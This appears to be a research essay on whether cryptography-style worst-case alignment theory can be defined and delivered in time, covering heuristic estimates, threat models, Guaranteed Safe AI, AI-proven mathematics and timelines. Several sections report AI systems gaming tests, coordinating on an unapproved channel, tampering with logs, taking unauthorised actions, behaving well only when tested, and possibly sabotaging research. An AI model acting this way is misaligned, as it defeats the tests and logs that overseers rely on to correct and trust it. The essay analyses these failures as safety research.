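ARC's researchers think proof is too strict a standard for neural networks. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed *heuristic arguments*, which give a best estimate that people can revise when they notice something new.

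Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when two internal conditions hold, and each holds on one input in 1,000. With no sign of a connection, a heuristic argument treats the conditions as independent and estimates a failure rate of one in a million. If someone then finds a feature that triggers both conditions, the estimate goes up. A proof that uses only the two frequencies can't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, because the conditions might always occur together. Testing would take about a million samples to see one failure, and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives this as the reason for not relying on sampling. Heuristic arguments also don't have to be short enough for a person to understand.

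In 2025 ARC researchers conjectured that an estimate based on a network's internal structure can always match sampling if one also knows how training produced the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a case of this conjecture for simple networks with random weights.

For example, a neuron in the first layer might multiply two independent inputs by 3 and 4, add the results, and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs follow standard bell curves, the sum follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. We can then calculate, without running the neuron, that its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2. In later layers, the values depend on one another and no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method carries forward a list of corrections, called *cumulants*.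 Longer lists give better estimates but take more computation.

For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. Their average squared error was about 1,000 times smaller in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error under 30%, while sampling would usually have found no examples.

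This is progress on a problem that matters for catastrophic risks, but it is far from a guarantee about a trained model. The theorem is about average error over random weights, and trained weights are far from random. Wu and colleagues expect to need the training history to separate what a network has learned from what is still random. Their method also needs an exact formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for what people type into a chatbot.

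Cryptographic assumptions also imply limits on what anyone can detect about a model's hidden behaviour and on what external filters can block. UK AISI wants theorists to work out the limits on detection.

### What separates the successes

Differential privacy concerns whether a trained model would be much the same without a particular example, and randomized smoothing concerns whether an answer would stay the same after a small change to the image. Both compare a system with itself, so neither requires anyone to define a good answer. People still have to choose ε, or the size of change that matters, and that choice can be contentious, as it was for the census. But they can publish their choice as a number, and there is no comparable number for honesty.

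In both cases researchers also changed the system to make the proof work. Private training limits each example's influence and adds noise. Smoothing's theorem requires no special training, but without such training its certificates on CIFAR-10 were almost useless. Gross and colleagues, by contrast, had to explain networks that had not been trained to be easy to explain. ARC hopes to eventually train networks on its own estimates of rare failures, though in a first small test this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

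Two successes can't show that both conditions are necessary, and researchers may find another way. *A perspective on AI safety* proposes basing guarantees on stable experimental regularities. If researchers did this, they could learn from a failed defence whether the algorithm or the assumption was at fault.

Alignment researchers could also look for properties that compare a model's behavior on different inputs. For example, they could require a model to act almost the same whether or not its input contains signs of a test. This requirement wouldn't define alignment, because a model that did harm in both cases would satisfy it, but it would make ordinary tests much more informative. Researchers would still have to define what counts as a sign of a test and find a training method that makes the requirement provable without making the model useless.

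## What a threat model for alignment would have to state

Cryptographers need a threat model before they can prove anything about a messaging app. The threat model states what they want to protect, what the adversary can see, do and compute, and what counts as a break. The table gives one for an app that encrypts messages between two people and one for an office AI agent that handles email, invoices and travel bookings. The messaging column starts with the eavesdropper in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, who reads every message, and adds the stronger powers that modern definitions allow.

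| | Encrypted messaging | AI agent doing office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the defender protects | The contents of the messages | The employer's money, files and reputation, and the interests of anyone the agent affects |
| Who the adversary is | Anyone except the sender and receiver | Outsiders who send the agent misleading messages, staff who misuse it, and possibly the model itself |
| What the adversary can see | Every encrypted message and every public key | For the model: everything in the inbox, and whatever it can work out about how people monitor it |
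| What the adversary can do | Block, change and repeat messages, and get other messages decrypted | Anything the agent's accounts allow, including things nobody has thought of |
| What the adversary can compute | Far fewer than 2^128 operations | For the model: a known number of operations, with unknown results |
| What counts as a break | Telling which of two messages someone sent noticeably more than half the time, or getting a forged message accepted | A seriously harmful action |

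A cryptographer could turn every entry in the messaging column into a rule of a security game. The column is exact partly because it leaves out so much, including a thief who unlocks the phone and an observer who only wants to know who is talking to whom.

The agent's employer can write narrow rules. "Never pay an account that isn't on the approved list" is as exact as a cryptographic definition, and ordinary software can enforce it. But the agent could obey this rule and still pay an approved supplier twice, or email a customer's medical records to the wrong person. The employer wants to rule out serious harm in general, and nobody knows how to define that exactly.

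The entry for computing power is vague for a different reason. Developers can count exactly how many operations a model performs, but nobody has a figure for how many it takes to find an action that looks fine to a human reviewer and isn't. In cryptography, a hardness assumption provides that figure, which makes the count informative. If finding a key takes about 2^128 operations, an attacker who can perform only 2^80 has about a 2^-48 chance of finding it.

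### Whether there is an adversary

A messaging app has adversaries no matter what its designers do. An AI agent that does office work has them too, such as a fraudster who hides instructions in an email. But worst-case alignment researchers worry most about the model itself, which would be an adversary only if its developers had accidentally made it one.

Yudkowsky thinks AI designers should reason like cryptographers, although he accepts that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right. One of his examples is Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that an AI motivated to get better at compressing what it senses would do science and create art. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI could score much better by building devices that encrypt long strings of zeros, recording their output, and then revealing the key. Encrypted zeros look random, so no program can compress them until it has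 the key, which lets it shrink them to almost nothing. The AI would have found this flaw by searching for a high score, much as an attacker might, even though nobody was attacking it.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objected that training usually has no such opponent. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time doesn't lose its effectiveness this way, because the algorithm that adjusts the weights does not adapt to defeat it. Pope thought such a technique would be very close to a full solution.

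If an attacker can try 500 independent attacks and the defence stops each with probability 99%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. By contrast, a developer who trains one model with Pope's technique runs a 1% risk. But if developers train 100 models and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad model is 63%. If a single bad model could do irreversible damage, a 99% success rate would be too low even without an attacker.

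Pope agreed that users attack models with clever prompts, but noted that the models don't attack themselves. He also doubted that good values require resistance to every possible input. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, but we don't conclude from this that everyone has bad values. He thought it mattered more whether a person or an AI tries to avoid such situations. He conceded that a bad enough failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI, but said this possibility does not make today's research adversarial.

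In another thread, a defender of Yudkowsky's position said that both sides want to avoid creating an adversary, and that Yudkowsky thinks avoiding it takes a cryptographer's level of suspicion. If that is right, Pope's point about training doesn't remove the need for that suspicion.

Christiano's doubt was more tentative than Pope's. He thought alignment was more about not introducing "adversarial consequentialists" (systems that plan against us), and said it wasn't clear that this game behaves the same way as the cryptographer's, though he did not say it was easier. A cryptographer assumes an attacker and tries to withstand it, while an alignment researcher may already have failed if training produces a capable attacker.

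### Training and the trained model

Shlegeris's distinction helps here, because a misaligned model may optimise against its overseers while the process that trains it does not. He wrote that if half of the models that training might find were aligned, we would have a 50% chance of surviving, because training does not search for the bad half. But a misaligned model would search for any gap its overseers had left.

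Suppose that 10% of the models training might produce are misaligned, and that a test catches 90% of those and passes every aligned model. A model that passes then has a 0.01 / (0.9 + 0.01), or about 1.1%, chance of being misaligned. If misaligned models can recognise the test and behave well during it, they all pass, and the chance stays at 10%.

A threat model for alignment therefore needs separate entries for training and for the trained model. The first should include an estimate of how often training produces a misaligned model. The second should list the model's powers, as a cryptographic threat model lists an adversary's. The entries also call for different answers to someone who calls a failure far-fetched. If the worry is about training, researchers should discuss how common misaligned models are. If the worry is about a model already working against them, the objector has to show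 that no harmful action exists or that the model couldn't find it.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, some AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what happened, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had approved. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the board. The agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheats. They also tried to tamper with logs.

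This looks a lot like what Yudkowsky feared. The agents hunted for flaws in the test and shared what they found, with no outsider involved. But they seem to have been interested mainly in how OpenAI scored the test, and OpenAI had asked them to hack something. At least one agent also recognised another agent's uploads as malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage that a reader quoted under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

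The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the non-profit that ran the investigation, wants future investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The answer matters to the dispute because Pope advises developers not to reward AIs for bad actions. If training rewarded the cheating, following that advice might solve much of the problem, but if the agents began cheating without that reward, Pope's position would look weaker.

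Anthropic's models also broke into real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described break-ins at three organisations, and the company disclosed a fourth case in September. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. If the models believed the testers, they did not know they were attacking real organisations, which is different from opposing the people in charge. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate these incidents independently. A faulty setup doesn't explain every case, however. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions an incident in which British government testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

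Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others. The rate is tiny, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. A security specialist would care more about the four real intrusions than about the rate.

Both companies also underestimated what the adversary in their tests could see and do. OpenAI's agents could communicate, and Anthropic's models could reach the internet. These were mistakes about ordinary computer systems, the part of an alignment threat model that people understand best.

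### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to formalize the whole threat model. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs without information about how the network produced them.

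The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps guarantees safety with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37% if ε is 0.001 and 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

Specifying harm may be more difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many kinds of facts about the world, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs, which is close to ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

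If developers replace harm with something they can measure, such as the number of complaints, an AI optimising for that measurement may improve it without reducing harm. For example, an office agent could reduce complaints by making the complaint form hard to find. Developers could instead try to learn the specification from people's choices, but even unlimited data of most kinds would fit more than one set of preferences.

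Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers can often define safety separately for each use. A self-driving car, for example, can have rules about driving and collisions even if nobody can define what it means for its cameras to recognise a pedestrian correctly. They also point out that the difficulty of defining safety isn't unique to their approach, since other approaches to AI safety also need some statement of what the AI should do.

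### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson argued that such proofs would be about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check the onboard software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about 20% of the risk to software.

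Dickson also thought that the most serious threats were too complicated to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, he argued, scientists would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would require measurements of the body's starting state. Someone who receives a proof about a DNA-making machine also can't easily check that the proof describes the machine in front of them.

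*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the 2024 paper's co-authors, answers that a world model can be imprecise if it errs on the safe side. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. In the virus case, the verifier could reject the sequence if any viral protein might let the virus into a human cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but nobody would have to simulate a body.

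This is a good answer to the objection about simulation, but it relies on a narrow definition of harm. A virus that can't enter human cells would pass the check but could still destroy a staple crop.

Dickson claimed that supporters mostly expect failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe objected that the specification can itself allow a small probability of harm. That is true of the 2024 paper. Dickson had also quoted an earlier paper, by two of the 2024 paper's co-authors, which discussed AI that provably can't do certain harmful things.

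A commenter under Dickson's critique gave an example that applies directly to office work, in which a program sends only ordinary requests, but one of them triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. The program's developers can prove that it does what they intended, but to prove that it harms nothing else, they would have to describe everything else it might harm.

The co-author's reply contains two ways to avoid defining harm in general. One is to pair a complicated controller with a simple, trusted backup. The verifier then only has to show that, after the next few steps, the backup could still bring the system back to safety. An employer could similarly hold every payment for a day so that a clerk can cancel it. Whether a clerk can still cancel a payment is much easier to define than whether the payment is harmful, but nobody can take back a confidential file after an outsider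 has read it.

The other idea is to accept an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. A hostile AI could then influence people by at most one bit, because it could only give that answer or decline. This would work for finding the prime factors of a number, but not for replying to a customer's email, because there is no uniquely correct reply.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended, and recommends it for areas such as power grids and supply chains. Much office work would presumably fall outside its scope too. One critic, commenting on the reply, asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology that errs on the safe side, or specify that an AI must not exploit that psychology. The critic also wanted an estimate of how much valuable work would remain if people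 used such AIs only for tasks with formal proofs. A comment on the reply called it "risible" to claim that researchers could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. That seems too strong in general, since they already do so for some software and control systems, but it is currently fair for an agent that writes emails.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding a version of the plan since 2024 through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme first directed by Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

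In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had stopped the part of the Safeguarded AI programme that would have developed specialised AI. General models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. His successor, Ammann, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She wrote that £18 million had moved to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, has cancelled a planned funding round for physical systems, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects through its current call for applications.

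ARIA's stated reasons for the move were the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not the difficulty of defining harm. But the programme has moved to an area where definitions are easier. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall, and engineers can state exactly which traffic a firewall should block. Dickson had also recommended continuing to verify code.

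The longer-term plan still includes broader specifications, such as a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. That comparison works well when doing nothing is safe, but an office agent that does nothing might miss a tax deadline. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and ARIA has asked social scientists to study how the people affected could have a say.

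### Starting without a definition

Christiano points out that cryptographers also began with informal stories, which is a reason to keep trying to define harm even though nobody has managed it yet. In a forum exchange about a related question, one alignment researcher asked another to imagine the time before anyone had seen a bridge collapse from *resonance*, which happens when a force pushes in time with a structure's natural swing. The first researcher argued that anyone who proved such a bridge safe must have used an unrealistic assumption, and expected the same of proofs about AI in a complex environment.

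The other replied that a theory needs reasonable assumptions, not a list of every possible failure. If engineers prove that a bridge will stand under all forces up to a certain size and within a certain range of frequencies, they have ruled out collapse from resonance within those limits, even if they have never heard of resonance. In the simplest model of a swinging structure, with damping at 1% of the level that would stop it swinging altogether, a force in time with the swing moves it 1 / (2 × 0.01) = 50 times as far as a steady force of the same size. A deck that sags 1 cm under a steady force would swing 50 cm each way, and the engineers' proof would have to account for that swing.

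Cryptographers use the same kind of argument when they limit an attacker's computing power but leave the strategy open. It is a good reply to the claim that alignment theorists must foresee every way an AI could fail. But bridge engineers can check their assumptions by measuring wind and traffic, and they can recognize a collapse without a theory. An alignment theorist who made reasonable assumptions about an office agent's inputs would still have to say which of its actions were harmful.

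The commenter who seems to be Wei Dai doubted that people could work this out by the usual methods of computer science, where researchers can define most concepts fairly easily, prove theorems about them, and run an algorithm to see whether it works. The commenter expected these steps to be many times harder in alignment, so researchers might get near the right idea without being able to tell it from similar wrong ones. Even cryptographers took decades to get from "security" to definitions like *indistinguishability under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack*, the two-message guessing game against an adversary who can get other messages decrypted. According to the commenter, people broke all the earliest deployed public-key algorithms.

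Those breaks also helped, because a successful attack can show cryptographers what their definition lacks. An office agent's mistakes could similarly show its employer which rules are missing. If the agent pays a supplier twice, the employer can add a rule against duplicate payments. But this works only for harm that somebody notices. If an agent gradually steered its employer towards worse decisions by choosing which emails to summarise, the employer might never think to add a rule against it.

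## Whether alignment theory has enough time

Cryptographers typically took 20 to 30 years to get from a first scheme to wide use. Some forecasters now expect that, within about a year, AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. If they are right and alignment theory takes as long as cryptography did, it will be decades too late. But AI now proves theorems much faster than people can, so alignment theory may not take as long.

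### What the forecasts measure

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sharply shortened the group's forecasts for two kinds of AI. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at virtually every task. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, and they give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029.

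The main evidence Lifland and colleagues give is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. They calculate from this that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7 times. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The group's earlier work is a reason for caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported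 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. By November they thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The February and November comparisons measure different things, so both could be right, but forecasts that changed this much in three months could easily change again.

MIRI's researchers were much less specific. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. Two decades would give theorists until about 2045, only as much time as the shortest of cryptography's intervals.

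### The case that time is too short

Alignment theorists may not need the whole 20 to 30 years, because AI companies could adopt a good method within months. But cryptographers also took a long time to develop definitions. Goldwasser and Micali published semantic security in 1984, and others did not begin to define encryption that also reveals tampering until around 2000, about 16 years later. If somebody found alignment's equivalent of semantic security tomorrow, a similar delay would last until 2042.

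Progress in alignment theory so far gives little reason to expect people working alone to move faster. ARC offered prizes in early 2022 for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, and nobody seems to have solved the problem in the worst case since.

Christiano wanted theoretical and applied work to run in parallel, partly because in 2021 he saw an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming. He also thought that experiments might reveal unforeseen problems and that teams needed practice in building aligned systems. Developers would still need to measure some things about an algorithm that was good on paper. For example, theorists might show that an aligned model costs only a limited amount more to train, without establishing whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times.

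A shorter deadline strengthens the case for experimental work over worst-case theory. An experimental method that works most of the time can reduce risk next year, while a worst-case method with a known flaw has failed by its own standard. But Christiano thought that theoretical problems surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear account of why there isn't one. Even with little time left, a clear account of why alignment is hard could help by giving governments and companies a better reason to slow down.

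### Mathematics by AI in 2026

The best evidence that theory can go faster comes from mathematics. By 1 August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. OpenAI's Noam Brown confirmed that the company had tried other major problems and failed, according to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

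A month later OpenAI's agents settled a famous question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They proved that the equations can give a fluid infinite speed. The agents took about 88 hours, and writing and checking a formal version took another 17, according to a statement Willison quotes. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The formal proof is 17.4 million lines long, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

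Two results from 24 November are closer to the worst-case tradition because they concern linear programming, the problem that the simplex algorithm solves. One is a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, which means that its limit on the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, by contrast, can need more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits.

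The other result disproves the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*. The simplex algorithm moves along the edges of a many-sided solid, so it can be fast only if a short path exists. Hirsch asked whether a solid with n faces in d dimensions always has a path of at most n − d edges between any two corners. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are 6 − 3 = 3 edges apart. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a solid that needs a slightly longer path, so mathematicians asked instead whether some fixed polynomial in n and d is always enough. OpenAI's model constructed solids for which no polynomial is enough, and Lean checked the proof.

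The mathematician Gil Kalai organised open online collaborations on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and on the sunflower conjecture, a problem about families of sets, in 2015. Kalai (2026) wrote in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI's papers resolved both conjectures on the same day.

Proving a theorem doesn't make it useful. In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results in 372 papers by OpenAI's model. He had no doubt that some of the ideas would be useful once mathematicians understood them, but people need a long time to understand 372 papers.

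### AI and theorems for alignment

Nobody seems to have published a major alignment theorem that AI discovered. The closest example comes from Resolution, an organisation that researchers from UK AISI and the research group Timaeus founded in 2026. Irving, one of the inventors of debate, is its chief scientist. Resolution aims for higher confidence in alignment than current methods give, and wants to automate much of the research. Coefficient Giving has granted it up to $160 million for this work, part of which depends on hiring and computing needs.

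Resolution's researchers used AI to write a formal proof of Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities. Roughly, the theorem is that one can replace a shape that has sharp points or self-crossings with a smooth one in a controlled way. It underlies *singular learning theory*, which relates what a model learns to the shape of its error as a function of its weights. That shape usually has many such points. One researcher and some AI agents wrote a 112-page plan, and other agents carried it out. This took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced around 600,000 lines of Lean (Clark 2026, *Import AI 478*).

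Mathematicians already knew the theorem, but Resolution has used the formal library to extend parts of singular learning theory. Few people would have spent years formalising such a long proof just so that alignment researchers could build on it, so AI has at least made some previously impractical theoretical projects feasible.

### Why a machine can check a proof but not a definition

In a formal proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from two earlier lines, one stating A and the other stating that A implies the new line. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) traces this definition to David Hilbert about a century ago. A program can check each line without interpreting it, so a proof of 17.4 million lines can be checked even though nobody will ever read all of it. People need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses.

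It is easy to tell whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis proves the intended statement, because mathematicians have known that statement since 1859. It is harder with Navier-Stokes. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested. A proof checker would accept either version if its proof was correct.

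The Hirsch result is a good example of a correct proof about a questionable definition. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts believed the result because of the Lean certificate, without reading the proof, but considered its practical relevance limited. The smallest of the new solids apparently has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. More importantly, real simplex software doesn't walk exactly from corner to corner. Among other tricks, it slightly changes the limits in the problem, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that versions which do this run in polynomial time. Only someone who knows how the software works can see that the path model grossly oversimplifies it.

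An alignment theorem could fail in the same way. A theorist might define a model as "honest" if its answers are correct whenever people can check them, and then prove that ARC's unwanted reporter, which gives whatever answer a person watching the video would believe, is honest. The proof would pass Lean, but the reporter would still report that the diamond was safe after a thief had fooled the camera.

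AI can help with definitions too, by looking for behaviour that satisfies a proposed definition but is clearly bad. This is the critic's role in Christiano's method, and a person can often recognise a good counterexample in minutes. Cryptographers improved many definitions after somebody found an attack, so finding attacks faster could help researchers improve definitions faster. This is harder for behaviour that people can't judge even when they see it, which is the kind that worries worst-case researchers most.

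### Judging automated alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement, such as a model's score on a test, has improved. In normal science, which for Carlsmith includes mathematics, they use experiments or established methods of checking. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think the work through, as in philosophy, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

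By this division, proving an alignment theorem is normal science, and choosing what to prove is largely conceptual work. AI capabilities research includes a lot of number-go-up work, which suggests it will be easier to automate than alignment theory as a whole.

Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. Evaluators can examine the research itself, perhaps with help from other AIs, or the process that produced it. For example, they can test whether an AI's behaviour on tasks they can check predicts its behaviour on tasks that are harder to check. These experiments are normal science, so AI could do many of them first and use the results to make conceptual work easier to trust. To test an AI's judgement of definitions, researchers could give it old cryptographic models with known gaps, such as the SSH model that left out the length field. The AI has probably read about the famous cases, so the gaps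 would need to be obscure or unpublished.

All this becomes harder if the AI is working against its evaluators, because it might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Machine-checked proofs protect against false theorems, regardless of who wrote them, but not against an AI that deliberately puts a flaw in a definition or withholds a good theorem.

In the Riemann and Hirsch proofs, AI answered questions that people had already posed. Open-ended research also takes judgement about what to try.

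In a typical run of the AI Futures Project's model that matches METR's estimate, AI equalled the median human researcher at judging which experiments to run by September 2026. This is a modelled estimate rather than the result of a direct test, and it covers judgement about experiments, not definitions.

### Theory must speed up more than capabilities

Faster AI helps theorists but also brings their deadline closer. Suppose alignment theory needs 20 more years of work at the pace people managed without AI, and developers working at their historical rate are four years from systems too capable to correct. If AI doubles the speed of both, theorists need ten years and have two. They would still need to work five times as fast to finish in time.

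If capabilities research goes 1.7 times as fast, the four years shrink to about 2.4, and theory has to go 8.5 times as fast to fit 20 years of work into them. AI may well speed up proofs by more than that. But if proofs were half of the work, making them instantaneous would only cut the 20 years to ten. Even with instantaneous proofs, theory would go 8.5 times as fast only if the definitions and everything else still done at human speed made up no more than about 12% of the work.

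Theorists who use AI could also reduce the time they have left. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* raises this concern about work on automating research. Its stated expectation is that Resolution will make the best use of existing AI and avoid automation research that might improve general capabilities. That seems sensible, although it might be hard to develop a method that helps AI choose better definitions without also helping it choose better experiments.

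Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that AI's success in mathematics implies short timelines but doesn't think it makes catastrophe more likely. He considers it lucky for safety that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world, since people might use the research ability first. The benefit depends on how long this gap lasts, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were already acting on real systems.

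More research may not be enough either. In a debate with Irving in August 2026, Yudkowsky said he suspected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence. Irving indicated strong disagreement, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026). If Yudkowsky is right, a tenfold speed-up might only let people find out sooner that they should stop.

### Betting on AI coming late

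Theorists can accept forecasts that AI will come soon and still defend their work as a hedge in case they are wrong. Theory might do much more good than experiments if AI comes late, even though experiments might do more good if it comes soon.

Let p be the chance that dangerously capable AI is at least 20 years away. Assume that a given budget spent on theory cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if AI comes late, but only 0.2 points if it comes early. The same budget spent on experiments cuts the risk by 1 point either way. The expected reduction from theory, in percentage points, is

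5p + 0.2(1 − p),

which is more than 1 when p is above one in six, or about 17%. With a 30% chance that AI comes late, theory wins by 1.64 to 1. With a 10% chance, it loses by 0.68 to 1. If "moderately surprised" in *The Problem* means something like 10–20%, the bet is close to even on these invented figures.

The assumption about experiments is probably unfair, because experimenters would also have more time if AI came late. If they could then cut the risk by 3 points, theory would be the better choice only if p were above about 29%.

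A more serious objection is that funders could wait. If AI hasn't arrived by 2030, they could pay for theory then and still have many years left. Suppose a team that started in 2030 could get 4 of the 5 points. Starting now would add only 1 point in the late case, and with p at 30% the expected benefit would fall to 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.44 points. Experiments would be worth at least 0.7 points from the early case alone. Funding theory now therefore makes the most sense for work that is hard to start later, such as training theorists and finding good problems, and for work whose early results would greatly speed up later work.

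AI assistance changes the calculation more than small changes in p do. If it raised theory's benefit in the early case from 0.2 points to 0.8, theory would be worth 1.22 points even with p at 10%. AI would presumably help experimenters too, so theory would gain ground on experiments only if AI helped theorists more. The first few theorists probably add more than the hundredth, which is another reason to split the budget and do both kinds of work at once.

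### Buying time with a slowdown

Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement. In the illustration above, with capabilities research going 1.7 times as fast as before, theorists with no help from AI would need a complete pause of nearly 18 years. With a two-year pause, they would need to work about 4.6 times as fast as before, instead of 8.5 times. Holding capabilities research to half its historical rate would give them eight years, so they would need to work 2.5 times as fast.

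In December 2022 Christiano guessed that concern about AI would delay development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario heading for disaster. He thought institutions and politics would make longer delays difficult. Carlsmith sees a sustained global pause and slow AI development as alternatives to automating alignment research, but thinks it unwise to count on either.

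A slowdown would give theorists its full length in extra time only if it covered every developer near the frontier, including those in China, where Lifland and colleagues think the government could probably steal an American company's training methods. It would also have to cover research into better training methods, because companies that stopped training larger models but kept improving their methods could make up much of the lost time as soon as the slowdown ended. Theorists would also have to keep access to the best existing AI, or the slowdown would delay their work too.

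The value of a pause also depends on when it happens. A pause in 2015 would have given theorists more time but no AI that could prove theorems. Irving told Reed (2026) that he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, so evidence from weaker models might then stop being a good guide. The most valuable time to pause would be shortly before that shift, when AI can already do much of the theorists' work but people can still check and correct it.

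Governments would also need a rule for when to resume. They can't wait for a proof that the next system is safe, because nobody has defined what the proof should establish. They could instead set a condition that companies could meet much sooner, such as independent teams reliably finding hidden aims that were planted on purpose, although that would not rule out hidden aims that arose by accident.
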